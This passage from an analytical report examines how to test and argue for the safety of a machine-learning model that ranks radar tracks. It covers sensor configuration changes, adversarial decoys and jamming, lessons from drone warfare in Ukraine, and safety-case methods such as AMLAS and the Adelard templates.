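Postol supports the idea with calculated trajectories and estimated battery positions, but no radar recordings from the war. The idea fits the loss of the F/A-18, which Patriot classed as a ballistic missile, better than that of the Tornado, whose own flight path matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Army could test it by flying an aircraft through an area that two batteries cover and counting false tracks with the second radar on and then with it off. If Postol is right, a battery that passed every test on its own could start reporting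 false missiles when another battery arrived nearby, even though its own configuration had not changed.

### Radars that adjust themselves

The changes described so far happen once, and somebody usually knows about them. A cognitive radar changes its settings continually during use. *Cognitive Radars* (Greco, Gini and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a radar that senses its surroundings, learns about the targets and the background, and then adapts to suit its mission. It might switch waveform to avoid interfering with a broadcasting channel, or adjust it until its tracks reach a required accuracy.

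*Cognitive Radar Principles for Defence and Security Applications* (2019) lists further adjustments. The radar can fit its search pattern to a terrain map or change frequency when reflections from the sea weaken an echo. It can also use weather data and maps of wind turbines. These methods could reduce many of the clutter problems at the coastal site, so a force has good reason to want them.

The settings now depend on the surroundings, which causes difficulty for the ranking model. Suppose the radar narrows its bandwidth whenever it rains. Nearly all the narrow-band tracks in the training data then come from rainy days, when few people fly light aircraft. If a nearby transmitter makes the radar narrow its bandwidth on a sunny afternoon, the model receives narrow-band tracks of light aircraft, which were rare in its training data.

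Tests also become harder to repeat. Developers can fly a drone along the same route twice, but a different flock of gulls on the second flight may lead the radar to choose different waveforms. If the drone's rank changes, they need to find out whether the gulls, the waveforms or both caused it. *High Fidelity RF Clutter Modeling and Simulation* (2022) simulates a cognitive radar that chooses the waveform that makes the target stand out most from clutter and noise for a fixed transmitted energy. The paper says that new technologies of this kind need the most data for testing. A simulator can repeat the same flock exactly, but it can't show that real gulls would lead the radar to choose the same waveforms.

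### How high-ranked tracks get better data

Some radars steer their beams electronically and can observe chosen objects more often. *Split-Aperture Phased Array Radar Resource Management for Tracking Tasks* (2025) treats the choice as a problem of dividing resources among tasks. The radar picks settings that maximise ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + …, where u₁ is the usefulness of the result for the first task, from 0 to 1, and ω₁ is that task's weight. The weights add up to 1, and the tasks together can't use more than a fixed total of resources.

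Researchers also train models to make such choices. *Multi-Target Radar Search and Track Using Sequence-Capable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes one for fighter radars, which must choose between searching for new targets and revisiting known ones. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2025) uses a similar method to divide a radar's time under a fixed budget. Learning is appealing because methods that rely on statistics gathered beforehand may struggle when the surroundings change quickly, according to *Learning-Based Resource Management in Integrated Sensing and Communication Systems* (2025).

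If a force uses the ranking model's scores as the weights, the model influences the quality of its own inputs. Say the coastal site replaces its radar with one that can make 15 track updates a second. If the site divided these equally among 60 tracks, each track would be updated every four seconds. Instead, it updates the ten listed tracks every second and the other 50 every ten seconds, which also takes 15 updates a second.

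After 20 seconds of straight flight, a line fitted through a track's positions gives a speed error of about 1.8 metres per second if the track is listed and about 3.5 if it is unlisted. The delay differs more. If the model needs five updates before its score settles, that takes about five seconds for a listed track and about 50 for an unlisted one. The drone in eleventh place would fly 2.5 kilometres in those 50 seconds, and the tracking program would be more likely to lose it in a turn.

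The loop then extends into the next version of the model through its training data. In an hour, the ten listed tracks supply 36,000 updates and the other 50 supply 18,000, so a sixth of the tracks provide two-thirds of the data. Developers who discard sparse tracks as poor quality would make the imbalance worse. The operator also points the camera mostly at listed tracks, so most confirmed identities belong to them. If the developers label every unchecked track harmless, the training data will include the drone in eleventh place as a harmless object, and retraining will teach the model to rank similar drones low.

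A poor track doesn't always lose rank, because noise can make an object look fast and threatening. Giving a track higher priority when it is more uncertain, as in the 2011 radar-management paper, partly breaks the loop, but the developers still don't learn what the object was.

The site could also set aside some radar time for tracks chosen at random. If the radar gave one unlisted track an extra update every second for 20 seconds, then moved to the next, it would produce good data on three such tracks a minute. The listed tracks would get an update every 1.1 seconds instead of every second. Because each unlisted track would have a one-in-50 chance of selection, developers could count each selected track 50 times when estimating what the unlisted tracks contain. They would still need the camera or another independent source to identify the objects.

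### Recording settings and choosing steadier inputs

Developers can't investigate a configuration change that nobody recorded. The coastal site could attach the waveform, scan interval, software versions, location, last alignment check and list of working sensors to every track update. At 15 updates a second and 100 bytes per record, this comes to about 130 megabytes a day, which is easy to store. Old equipment that doesn't report its settings is likely to be a bigger problem, and so is secrecy. A file of waveforms would help an opponent, so the force would have to protect the training data accordingly.

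A log also contains only what the equipment registers. If the unit near Tehran had kept such a log, it might have recorded a correct alignment all morning. The site therefore needs physical checks as well, such as pointing the camera at a lighthouse whose bearing the crew knows.

Developers can also choose inputs that depend less on sensor settings. A speed fitted over a fixed four-second window has an error of 16 to 18 metres per second whether the radar scans every second or every four seconds. Raw echo strength is a poor input because it falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the power. Correcting for distance and transmitted power gives an estimate of how strongly the object reflects, though this still varies with radar frequency and viewing angle.

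These inputs also have drawbacks. A four-second window responds slowly when the drone turns, and a correction that uses the wrong transmitted power adds its own error. Averaging everything to match the worst radar would lose the benefit of a better one.

Another option is to give the model the configuration as an input, so it can learn how to treat each setting. The training data must then include both hostile and harmless tracks from each setting, as with winter clutter. If the site used its fastest scan only during drone trials, the model could learn to raise scores whenever the radar scanned quickly.

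### Testing 576 combinations

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to find out whether anything has stopped working. Suppose the coastal site's radar has four waveforms, three scan rates, three software versions and two possible locations. The camera, broadcast receiver and IFF interrogator can each be working or not. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 576 configurations.

To support a miss rate below 1%, the developers would need 299 drone flights without a miss for each configuration, or about 172,000 flights in all. At ten flights a day, this would take 47 years, even if every flight counted as independent.

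Recordings reduce the number of flights needed. If the site stores the raw echoes, developers can run them through all three software versions, because new software doesn't change what the antenna received. They can delete the camera's data to represent a broken camera, or drop three scans out of four to represent a slower radar. Dropping scans is only an approximation, since a slower antenna also spends longer on each object and may detect it better. New waveforms and locations need fresh flights, because the old recordings don't contain those echoes. That leaves eight combinations to fly, which would take about 2,400 flights, or eight months at the same rate.

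When replay isn't possible, testers can test every pair of settings instead of every combination. For the coastal site, 12 well-chosen configurations cover every pair, such as waveform 3 with a broken camera. This finds faults that two settings cause together, but it can miss one that appears only when waveform 3, the fastest scan and a broken camera coincide. Dividing the same number of flights among 12 configurations also leaves little evidence about each.

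The number of possible configurations grows further when sensors work together. One radar with four waveforms, three scan rates and three software versions has 36 settings. Two such radars have 1,296 combinations and three have 46,656. A cognitive radar that selected one of four waveforms separately for each of 60 tracks would have 4⁶⁰ possible combinations, a number with 37 digits. No test programme could cover them one by one, so developers would have to test the software that makes the selections and limit what it may select.

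The simplest limit is a list of permitted configurations. If the radar uses a configuration that isn't listed, the system could switch to hand-written rules or mark the model's ranks as untested. For a cognitive radar, the limit might be a range, such as scan intervals between one and four seconds, with tests at both ends and at points between. Either limit makes the radar less useful. An operator may need an unlisted waveform to detect a weak target in heavy rain, and would have to choose between better detection and a tested ranking. The list also has to be updated, because one new software version adds another 192 configurations. The certification rules determine which changes need new approval.

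Cameras and other sensors can break even if a force forbids untested waveforms. On the night USS Gettysburg fired at friendly jets, its IFF, data link and radar coverage had all been degraded at some point within a few hours. Developers therefore need to test sensor combinations that nobody would choose, including several failures at once, and decide in advance when too few sensors are working for the model to rank tracks.

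## What is test evidence worth once an adversary adapts?

An adversary can look for tracks that a ranking model ranks badly and then produce more of them. Geese, storms and broken cameras also change the model's inputs, but not in response to its errors. Test evidence can therefore lose its value against an adversary even while the coastal site, its sensors and its weather stay the same.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

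Suppose attackers can approach the site on 100 flight profiles, each a combination of route, height and speed. The model ranks the drone correctly on 99 of them and always misses it on the other. If attackers use all the profiles equally often, the model misses 1% of attacks. If they find the profile it misses and use only that one, the miss rate rises to 100%, although the model hasn't changed.

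In symbols, if w₁ is the share of attacks that use profile 1 and m₁ is the share of those attacks that the model misses, then:

Average miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Worst-case miss rate = the largest of m₁, m₂, …

Weather changes the weights w regardless of the miss rates m, but an opponent can put all the weight on the profile with the highest miss rate. Even if the opponent uses the blind profile for only half its attacks, at least half of all its attacks will get past the model.

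Another model might miss 1% of attacks on every profile. Its average is the same, but its worst case is also 1%, so it is much safer against an opponent that adapts. An ordinary test may not distinguish the two models. By the zero-failure calculation, 299 random flights without a miss support an average miss rate below 1%. But if the blind profile makes up only one in 1,000 of the flights testers draw from, there is a 74% chance that none of the 299 will use it. Testers would need 29,900 flights to support the 1% claim separately for each of 100 profiles, and would still not have tested any profile that nobody had listed.

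Almost every sensor has a blind spot, such as the far side of a hill, so the worst-case failure rate across all possible flight profiles is usually 100% and is not much use by itself. A useful claim covers only a stated set of flight profiles that an opponent could discover, fly and afford.

*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) presents a planning method meant to limit the worst case for an uncrewed ISR aircraft. The aircraft carries a list of threat types, such as one that transmits radar continuously and one that listens passively. It first plans for the worst type on the list, then drops types that its observations make implausible. In simulation, it gathered more information and exposed itself less often than an aircraft that always planned for the worst. The guarantee holds only while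 the true type remains on the list. The method also assumes that the threat at each location has one fixed type, and it does not model the threat's decisions. A real opponent could behave passively until the aircraft dropped the aggressive types, and then switch.

### How opponents can mislead a ranking model

The public literature describes several kinds of adaptation, which would affect the coastal site in different ways:

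| Adaptation | Example | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Cheap unarmed drones fly in beside armed ones | Decoys take places on the list |
| Imitation of harmless traffic | A drone flies like a light aircraft | The drone ranks too low |
| Saturation | Twenty attack drones arrive together | Ten of them don't fit on the list |
| Deceptive jamming | A transmitter creates false radar echoes | False tracks appear, or a real track drifts off its object |
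| Altered inputs | A painted pattern confuses the image classifier | An object gets the wrong type and score |
| Poisoned training data | Misleading examples enter the data for retraining | The next version ranks a real threat low |

Decoys and saturation can push real threats off the list even when the model scores every track sensibly. If ten of the 20 drones are decoys that look just like the armed ones, about five armed drones will be missing from the list on average. If the decoys look more threatening, all ten armed drones could be missing. Target recognition has long had this problem. DARPA's *TRACE*, a page on a completed US military research programme, warned that adversaries could use decoys and background traffic to make recognition software less effective.

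Altered inputs are more specific to machine learning. *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (Majumder, 2024) summarises experiments in which researchers added calculated noise to radar images, or to the signal records behind them, and then trained networks on the altered examples to make the networks more resistant. In these digital tests, the attacker has direct access to the data, which an opponent without access to the site's computers wouldn't have.

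An adversary can poison training data without introducing any false labels. If an opponent flew unarmed drones past a defended site for a year, the operator could correctly label every one harmless, and retraining on those labels would make the model give a low rank to an armed drone on the same route. No confirmed military case appears to be public. Developers could guard against this kind of poisoning by checking that each new version of the model still ranks a fixed set of hostile test tracks as high as the old version did.

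### Drones and decoys in Ukraine

Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine show how quickly the mix of tracks can change in a war. The published figures describe whole air defences and come largely from Ukraine's military. It is unclear from the accounts whether a learned model ranked the tracks.

In February 2025, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said that half the drones Russia launched were decoys, meant to overwhelm the defences and use up expensive missiles. "Everything is red", he said of the air picture display (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). In October that year, he put the share at 40% (*Enemy uses 60% Shaheds and 40% decoy drones in attacks*). Anokhin (2026) reports 2,066 decoys among 5,131 drones, also about 40%, in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation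 (2026) puts drones other than the Shahed type, most of them decoys, at about 37% in February 2026. The largest single-night attack of 2025, on 7 September, included 810 drones (Kyiv Dialogue, 2025, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X*).

The share of decoys barely changed from October to February, but Russia kept changing the decoys themselves. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025) describes wooden decoys with equipment that makes them look like large transport aircraft on radar. Gun crews sometimes fired 30 to 40 shells at one drone without hitting it. Each shell cost about $9,000, for a total of up to $360,000.

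Another decoy, a foam drone called the Gerbera, can also carry explosives or locate air-defence positions. Adevărul's *O nouă provocare pentru apărarea antiaeriană ucraineană* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Ukrainian radio specialist published pictures of a wrecked Gerbera adapted to carry a small second drone. Nobody recovered the second drone, so its task is uncertain. A model trained on unarmed Gerberas to rank them low could now rank an armed one too low, an example of concept shift. Ranking every Gerbera high would avoid that error but let unarmed ones crowd the top of the list.

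The drones also got faster. According to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), Ukraine's interceptor drones flew almost 55% more missions in March than in February. Russia then increased its launches of jet-powered drones from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, reports that Ukraine's interception rate fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, mainly because of faster drones. About 160 more drones got through in July than would have at June's rate.

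The fall in the average interception rate understates the difference between propeller drones and jets. Welsch counts 5,744 drones in June and 4,861 in July, so jets rose from about 6% of the total to about 31%. If the interception rate for each type stayed constant, these figures imply rates of about 91% for propeller drones and 78% for jets. These estimates are rough because they combine counts from two sources and attribute the whole fall to the larger share of jets. By mid-August, jets made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some attacks, according to a Ukrainian Air Force statement quoted in Rozouvan's *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (2026). With that mix, the same two rates would give an average interception rate of 82%.

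More effective interceptors may not have been Russia's only reason for switching to jets. Welsch cites Ukrainian intelligence that one jet model had been in mass production since January, before the rise in interceptor missions. Whatever the reason, recordings from that spring would have included few jets for training or testing a machine-learning model.

Ukraine's defences adapted too. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%* reports that the rate had already fallen from 98% in February 2025 to as low as 80% in October. It later recovered to June's 90.1%. A test from any one of those months would have been a poor guide to performance half a year later.

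### RAND's doubts about hiding from military AI

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, studied whether opponents could use altered inputs outside the laboratory. They imagined US forces looking for a valuable enemy object with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies.

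In an outdoor trial, researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone, with and without printed patterns designed to confuse three image detectors. The designers had complete knowledge of the detectors. Patterns added digitally reduced detection rates almost to zero, but the printed patterns disrupted detection only when the drone flew low. The researchers estimate that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances, which would rule it out for a moving vehicle.

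They also argue that a pattern that worked on 99% of video frames would still fail often enough to reveal the vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the detector would identify it about once every 3.3 seconds. That calculation assumes errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so the failures could come in clusters with long gaps between them, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer.

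Cruder methods often did as much damage as calculated attacks. In a test of software that identifies speakers, a calculated attack cut accuracy from 82% to 70%, while a simple distortion of the recording cut it to 32%. The comparison somewhat favours the simple method, because the calculated attack was designed for transcription software. In simulated radar images, strong reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's score from 57% to 32%, but the detector scored 56% after the researchers retrained it on such images.

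In another experiment, they trained an image classifier that was 73% accurate on ordinary pictures. Attackers with an exact copy of it cut its accuracy to 8%, and attackers who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. The pictures were simple and the attackers could change every pixel, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a camera in the field. But it suggests that keeping a model secret may not protect it once an opponent can alter its inputs.

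The study's newest sources date from 2022, and it leaves out decoys, deception and attacks through computer networks. Its sceptical conclusions are therefore good evidence about painted patterns but do not cover the wooden and foam decoy drones over Ukraine. Those drones can crowd an operator's list without exploiting any weakness specific to machine learning.

### A tracker designed to resist deceptive jamming

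A deceptive jammer records a radar's pulses and sends back delayed copies, so the radar registers a false object behind the real one. The false object moves away gradually, as a real aircraft might, and the tracking program can end up following it instead of the real one.

Calatrava, Ranganathan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets*, compared an unprotected tracker with two designed to resist this kind of jamming. They simulated four 50-second flights, some with sharp turns, 1,000 times each. The jamming drew the unprotected tracker off the aircraft. The protected trackers stayed on it, with position errors up to 20 metres smaller. Without jamming, the protected trackers were almost as accurate as the unprotected one after the first few seconds.

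One protected tracker continually estimated the distance between the real and false objects, while the other assumed this distance stayed within a fixed range. When the distance exceeded that range, the second tracker calculated a probability of jamming close to zero, although the jamming continued. It still followed the aircraft accurately, because the false object was too far away to mislead it. But an operator who relied on its jamming warning would have thought the jammer had stopped.

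At the coastal site, a 20-metre error would change the drone's estimated arrival time by only 0.4 seconds. Keeping the track matters more, because if the radar lost the drone and had to find it again, the model's score would take another 20 seconds to settle. The study did not include a ranking model or a real radar, and its jammers broadly matched the assumptions built into the protected trackers. It supports a claim about resistance to that type of jamming, and the claim stops applying when an opponent uses another type.

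### Physical limits and independent sensors

An opponent can't make a drone fly faster than its engine allows, whatever route it takes. If the fastest drone in service flies at 50 metres per second, it needs at least 200 seconds to cover ten kilometres. The site could therefore display every unidentified track within ten kilometres, whatever score the model gives it. This would support a worst-case claim that the operator gets at least 200 seconds' warning of any such drone, provided that the radar is tracking it and it hasn't been misidentified. Flying the model's blind profile would not keep a drone off the display. Like the earlier rule based on projected course, this rule would add gulls to the display.

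The claim no longer holds once a faster drone appears. Adevărul reports that the jet-powered Geran-5 can fly at up to 600 kilometres per hour. At that speed it would cover those ten kilometres in 60 seconds. Ukrainian intelligence disclosed the drone in January 2026, five months before jet launches began to rise sharply. A force could withdraw the 200-second claim when it receives such a report, instead of waiting for the first losses.

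Using independent sensors supports the claim that an opponent can't hide an object by deceiving only one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed pattern on a vehicle would not fool a radar. Euromaidan Press reports that helicopter crews with thermal cameras became Ukraine's most effective defence against Shaheds after the radar-deceiving decoys appeared. Its account doesn't separate the value of the cameras from that of the helicopters' mobility. Ukraine also had too few helicopters to cover approach corridors 60 to 70 kilometres wide.

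Multiplying the miss rates of independent sensors gives too optimistic a result against an opponent who adapts. If the radar-based ranking misses 5% of drones and the camera independently misses 10%, both miss only 0.5%. But an opponent can wait for fog that blinds the camera, which raises the combined miss rate to 5%. If the opponent also uses the blind profile, which the radar-based ranking misses, the rate rises to 100%. The 0.5% claim no longer holds once the opponent finds a condition that defeats both sensors, or once either sensor breaks.

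The software that combines the sensors can also discard useful evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car with a camera, a radar and a laser sensor killed a pedestrian. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed her classification at least six times and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A track-ranking system needs to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes, or a few doubtful classifications could erase the evidence that a drone is approaching.

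### Red-team trials and the adversary's costs

A red team is a group that plays the opponent and searches for ways to make a system fail. Its trial shows only that people with stated knowledge, equipment and time found the failures they reported and no others. Suppose a team tries 60 of the 100 profiles, chosen at random. If exactly one profile is blind, the team has a 40% chance of missing it. If the team does find it and the developers correct it, the trial gives little assurance that no other profile is blind.

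Trials can also show that a danger is smaller than it seemed. RAND's printed patterns worked far less well outdoors than on a computer. Its researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that the original researchers had reported only favourable examples. RAND recommends that the US military replicate attacks physically or in simulation to find out which ones matter. At the coastal site, the team should attack the whole chain, including the operator and the ten-place list. The team can't rely on the result after the developers retrain the model, the force changes a sensor, or the opponent gets equipment that the team didn't have.

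After that, safety depends on how soon the force notices a new attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update could take hours and retraining staff could take weeks, but they could give no typical time for noticing the attack, since that depends partly on luck. An opponent can make the attack harder to notice by flying one drone in 20 on the blind profile and spreading the rest evenly over all 100 profiles. The miss rate then rises from 1% to only about 6%, which the force might put down to bad luck.

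Some defences support the claim that an attack would take more money, time or skill than before. RAND recommends protecting training data and model details, which forces an opponent to build its own imitation of the model. In the classifier experiment, the model under attack was 18% accurate with that protection and 8% accurate without it. Spare models could replace one that an opponent had stolen, but when the training data was divided among three models, each was only 10% to 12% accurate under the attack that left the single model at 18%.

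An opponent at war can search for weaknesses by varying the routes of drones it is launching anyway. Attacking can also cost less than defending. Welsch reports that the Banderol, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, costs about a tenth as much as the Patriot interceptor that might shoot it down. He also cites a Ukrainian estimate that Russia builds around 3,000 jet-powered attack drones a month, although a shortage of engines slows production. A claim that jet-powered drones are too expensive to arrive in large numbers would no longer hold once Russia had enough engines.

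### Secrecy and outside review

Publishing the blind profile would help an opponent use it, so a force has good reason to keep such findings secret. But an outside reviewer who sees only the average miss rate of 1% can't tell that an opponent could raise it to 100%. RAND kept its study unclassified partly by testing a made-up communications system on public voice recordings, so readers must judge how well the results apply to real equipment.

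Secrecy also protects a system less the longer the system is used in combat. In La Nación's *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day*, Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, says that Russia's air defences have largely "given up their secrets" after years of war, which helps Ukraine find gaps in them. An opponent can learn from every drone it sends, whether or not the drone gets through, but a reviewer without security clearance still sees only what the defending force publishes.

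A force could let security-cleared reviewers from outside the development team examine every failure. It could then publish facts that would give an opponent little help, such as who ran the trials and when, what kinds of attack they tried, and how many failures remain uncorrected. The public would have to trust the reviewers about the details, but anyone could see from the date that a trial in early 2026 came before Russia's large-scale use of jet-powered drones.

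## What must a safety case for a ranking model argue?

A safety case for a ranking model must show how test results and records support a safety claim, such as "operators see approaching drones in time to act". It must also state the conditions under which that evidence supports the claim. A new season, a changed radar or an opponent's new equipment can make the evidence invalid even if the model has not changed.

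### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

In a report by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) define a claim as a statement about a property of the system. Evidence is the factual material that supports the claim, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. A claim that developers assert without justification is an assumption.

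The top claim of a safety case, such as "the ranking model is adequately safe", is usually too vague to test, so developers divide it into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. At the coastal site, one sub-claim might be that the model lists approaching drones in time, and another that it rarely gives a civil aircraft a high score. Developers must also justify the division, and Bloomfield and colleagues call this justification a side claim. Here the side claim is that the two sub-claims together amount to adequate safety. A reviewer could reject it because neither sub-claim covers friendly military aircraft.

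A defeater is a reason why a claim may fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a trial in which the model listed drones too late. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true, such as finding that every test flight took place in calm weather. Developers may be able to resolve the doubt about weather with more flights alone, but they can answer the failed trial only by changing the model or the claim.

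### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), sets out which records developers should produce as they build a model and provides a standard argument for each of its six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs.

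In the first stage, scoping, developers describe the system, its surroundings and its hazards, then assign the component its share of the safety requirements, in terms that would apply equally to hand-written rules. For the stop signs, they start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then allow for how many signs the car passes, how many camera frames show each sign, and the distance the car needs to stop. The resulting requirements are that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place real signs to within 1.2 metres.

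The coastal site can work backwards from the drone's arrival in the same way. It has 400 seconds. Starting a track takes eight, and checking ten listed tracks by camera takes up to 150. If the site needs 200 seconds to decide and respond, 42 seconds remain for the model. The developers set a limit of 30 seconds, leaving a margin of 12. They also restrict the scope to propeller drones flying at up to 50 metres per second and to at most 60 tracks at once.

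In the second stage, developers turn these needs into measurable requirements for the model. The York example uses mean average precision, a standard score for image detectors that accounts for missed signs, false detections and position errors. The detector must score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

A combined score is convenient but can conceal the failure that matters most. Suppose the coastal site's developers required drones to outrank 95% of harmless tracks on average. A model could meet this by ranking the drone first on 90% of flights and halfway down all 60 tracks on the other 10%. The operator would then fail to see one drone in ten. Paterson and colleagues expect developers to justify the chosen threshold, and to check it through expert review or simulation. For a ranking model, it is safer to measure the list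 itself:

> When the tracking program starts a track on a drone whose projected course passes within one kilometre of the site, the model shall rank the track in the top ten within 30 seconds and keep it there until the operator identifies it. It shall do this on at least 99% of approaches when all sensors are working, and on at least 95% when either the IFF interrogator or the civil broadcast receiver is out of service.

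The site also needs a limit on false hostiles, for example that fewer than one in 1,000 civil aircraft score above the alarm threshold. Otherwise, developers could meet the first requirement by giving a high score to anything that flies towards the site.

The third stage of AMLAS covers data, and its criteria are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevant data resemble the model's inputs in service, so the tracks for the coastal site should come from its own radar and tracking software. Complete data include drones and harmless traffic in every season and every permitted sensor configuration. For the data to be accurate, someone must have identified each object by camera or flight record instead of assuming that unchecked tracks were harmless. Balanced data have enough examples of each class, including drones.

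Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve. The six conditions in the York example have 1,728 combinations, although some may never occur on a road. The example's data also include too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

Developers divide the data into three sets: they use one to build the model and another to compare candidate models, and reserve the third for independent verification. As before, the coastal site should keep all of a day's tracks in the same set.

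In the fourth stage, model learning, developers record their design choices and the reasons for them. Suppose two candidate models meet both coastal requirements. Model A typically lists a drone in 12 seconds and flags one civil aircraft in 2,000, while model B takes 25 seconds and flags one in 20,000. Developers might choose B for a site under a busy airline route. If the force later moves the model to a front line with little civil traffic, it can see from the record that the reason for choosing B no longer applies.

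In the fifth stage, verification, people independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have not seen. They include difficult but realistic cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. They can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has a stated property. In the York example, the tool DeepCert proves that fog below a certain level will not change the detector's answer for any of the test images. Paterson and colleagues caution that such methods can't yet handle many of the large networks used in industry.

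A similar proof at the coastal site might show that a speed error of up to 18 metres per second can't push a recorded drone's score below 0.7. The proof would not rule out crowding, so the testers would also need to test the model on whole radar pictures.

In the last stage, deployment, developers list their assumptions about the sensors, computer and supporting software, then repeat the tests on the equipment that will run the model. The car in the York example needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely. If a similar loss of precision at the coastal site rounded a drone's score of 0.704 and a gull's score of 0.696 to 0.70, the order of the two tracks would become arbitrary.

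Deployment also includes plans for monitoring the system, because using it can reveal hazards that nobody foresaw. When a hospital team applied AMLAS to an aid for diagnosing prostate cancer, they found that the aid could correctly report cancer in a sample but mark too little of the tissue on its map. They had to reconsider the hazard analysis from the first stage.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so developers need other guidance for the operator, the camera and the wider site. It is also mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, so Palmas's drone-defence model, which learned by trial and error in simulation, would need an adapted version. The published use of AMLAS closest to track ranking may be a wildfire alert system, whose safety argument addresses two hazards, missed emergencies and false alarms.

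### Evidence for the listing requirement

Suppose independent testers fly a drone towards the coastal site once a day on 299 days, between April and September of two successive years. They record everything the sensors receive, then replay each flight with one sensor's data removed to simulate that sensor failing. The results below are invented and use the usual 95% confidence level.

| Sensors working | Required success rate | Drones listed late or not at all | Success rate the test supports |
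|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 0 of 299 | 99% |
| All except the IFF interrogator | 95% | 6 of 299 | 96% |
| All except the civil broadcast receiver | 95% | 30 of 299 | 87% |

The model meets the requirement in the first two configurations but not when the broadcast receiver fails, because airliners then appear silent and take up too much of the list. The developers must either improve the model or remove that configuration from the permitted list. If they remove it, the safety case must also explain what happens when the receiver fails. The display could, for instance, switch to a hand-written rule based on projected course.

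The 99% figure depends on several assumptions. Flights on different days must be independent, and the harmless traffic on those days must resemble the harmless traffic in service. The radar must scan every four seconds, as it did in the tests. Attackers must use the types of drone that the testers flew, and no more at once than the list can hold.

A reviewer can challenge each assumption separately. For example, if the testers had saved time by flying ten times a day, a within-day correlation of 0.1 would have made the 299 flights equivalent to about 157 independent flights. Those would have supported a success rate of only 98%, which is below the requirement, even though the model's performance would have been the same.

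### A new season, a radar update and a new decoy

The claim with all sensors working is that the model lists an approaching drone within 30 seconds on at least 99% of approaches. In October, migrating geese arrive. The site still has no more than 60 tracks, but 30 of them are now geese, and the model scores 40% of the geese, or twelve, above the drone. The drone therefore ranks thirteenth, although its score hasn't changed.

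The test flights took place between April and September, so they gave no direct support for the claim in October. A careful reviewer could have raised this as an undercutting defeater in August, before the geese arrived. The developers need to return to the data stage and collect autumn tracks, including some from drone flights. Until they have tested the model on those tracks, they can limit the claim to April through September.

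Suppose a change to the radar doubles the time between scans from four seconds to eight, so that it can look longer for weak echoes. The model still needs five updates before its score settles, which now takes 40 seconds and misses the 30-second limit on every approach. If the safety case records that meeting the limit depends on four-second scans, discovering this failure doesn't require a drone flight. If the developers retrained the model to settle after three updates, it would take 24 seconds, but they would have to verify the new model.

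A new decoy causes a different problem. An opponent sends 12 unarmed drones with one armed drone, and all 13 look the same to the radar. The model correctly ranks them above everything else, but the list has only ten places, so the armed drone has a 77% chance of being included. More training can't help if the inputs contain no difference to learn. The developers have to go back to scoping and change the system, perhaps by grouping drones that fly together into one entry or by adding a second camera.

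### How the other methods differ

AMLAS gives a development team a sequence of tasks, whereas the Adelard report by Bloomfield and colleagues offers argument templates for users to adapt. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a machine-learning sensor and changes to the system over time. The monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. At the coastal site, these guards might warn of more than 60 tracks, a failed receiver, or ranks that jump about for no clear reason.

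Paterson and colleagues criticise the Adelard templates for giving no guidance on how to connect the safety argument to model development. This criticism is somewhat harsh, since the templates do treat the development process as a source of confidence, but AMLAS is much more explicit about which record supports which claim. The Adelard report gives more help with challenging the argument, so the coastal site could use AMLAS to produce its evidence and Adelard's defeaters to look for weaknesses in it. Adelard has since extended its work on AI safety to nuclear power in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the UK's nuclear regulator published.

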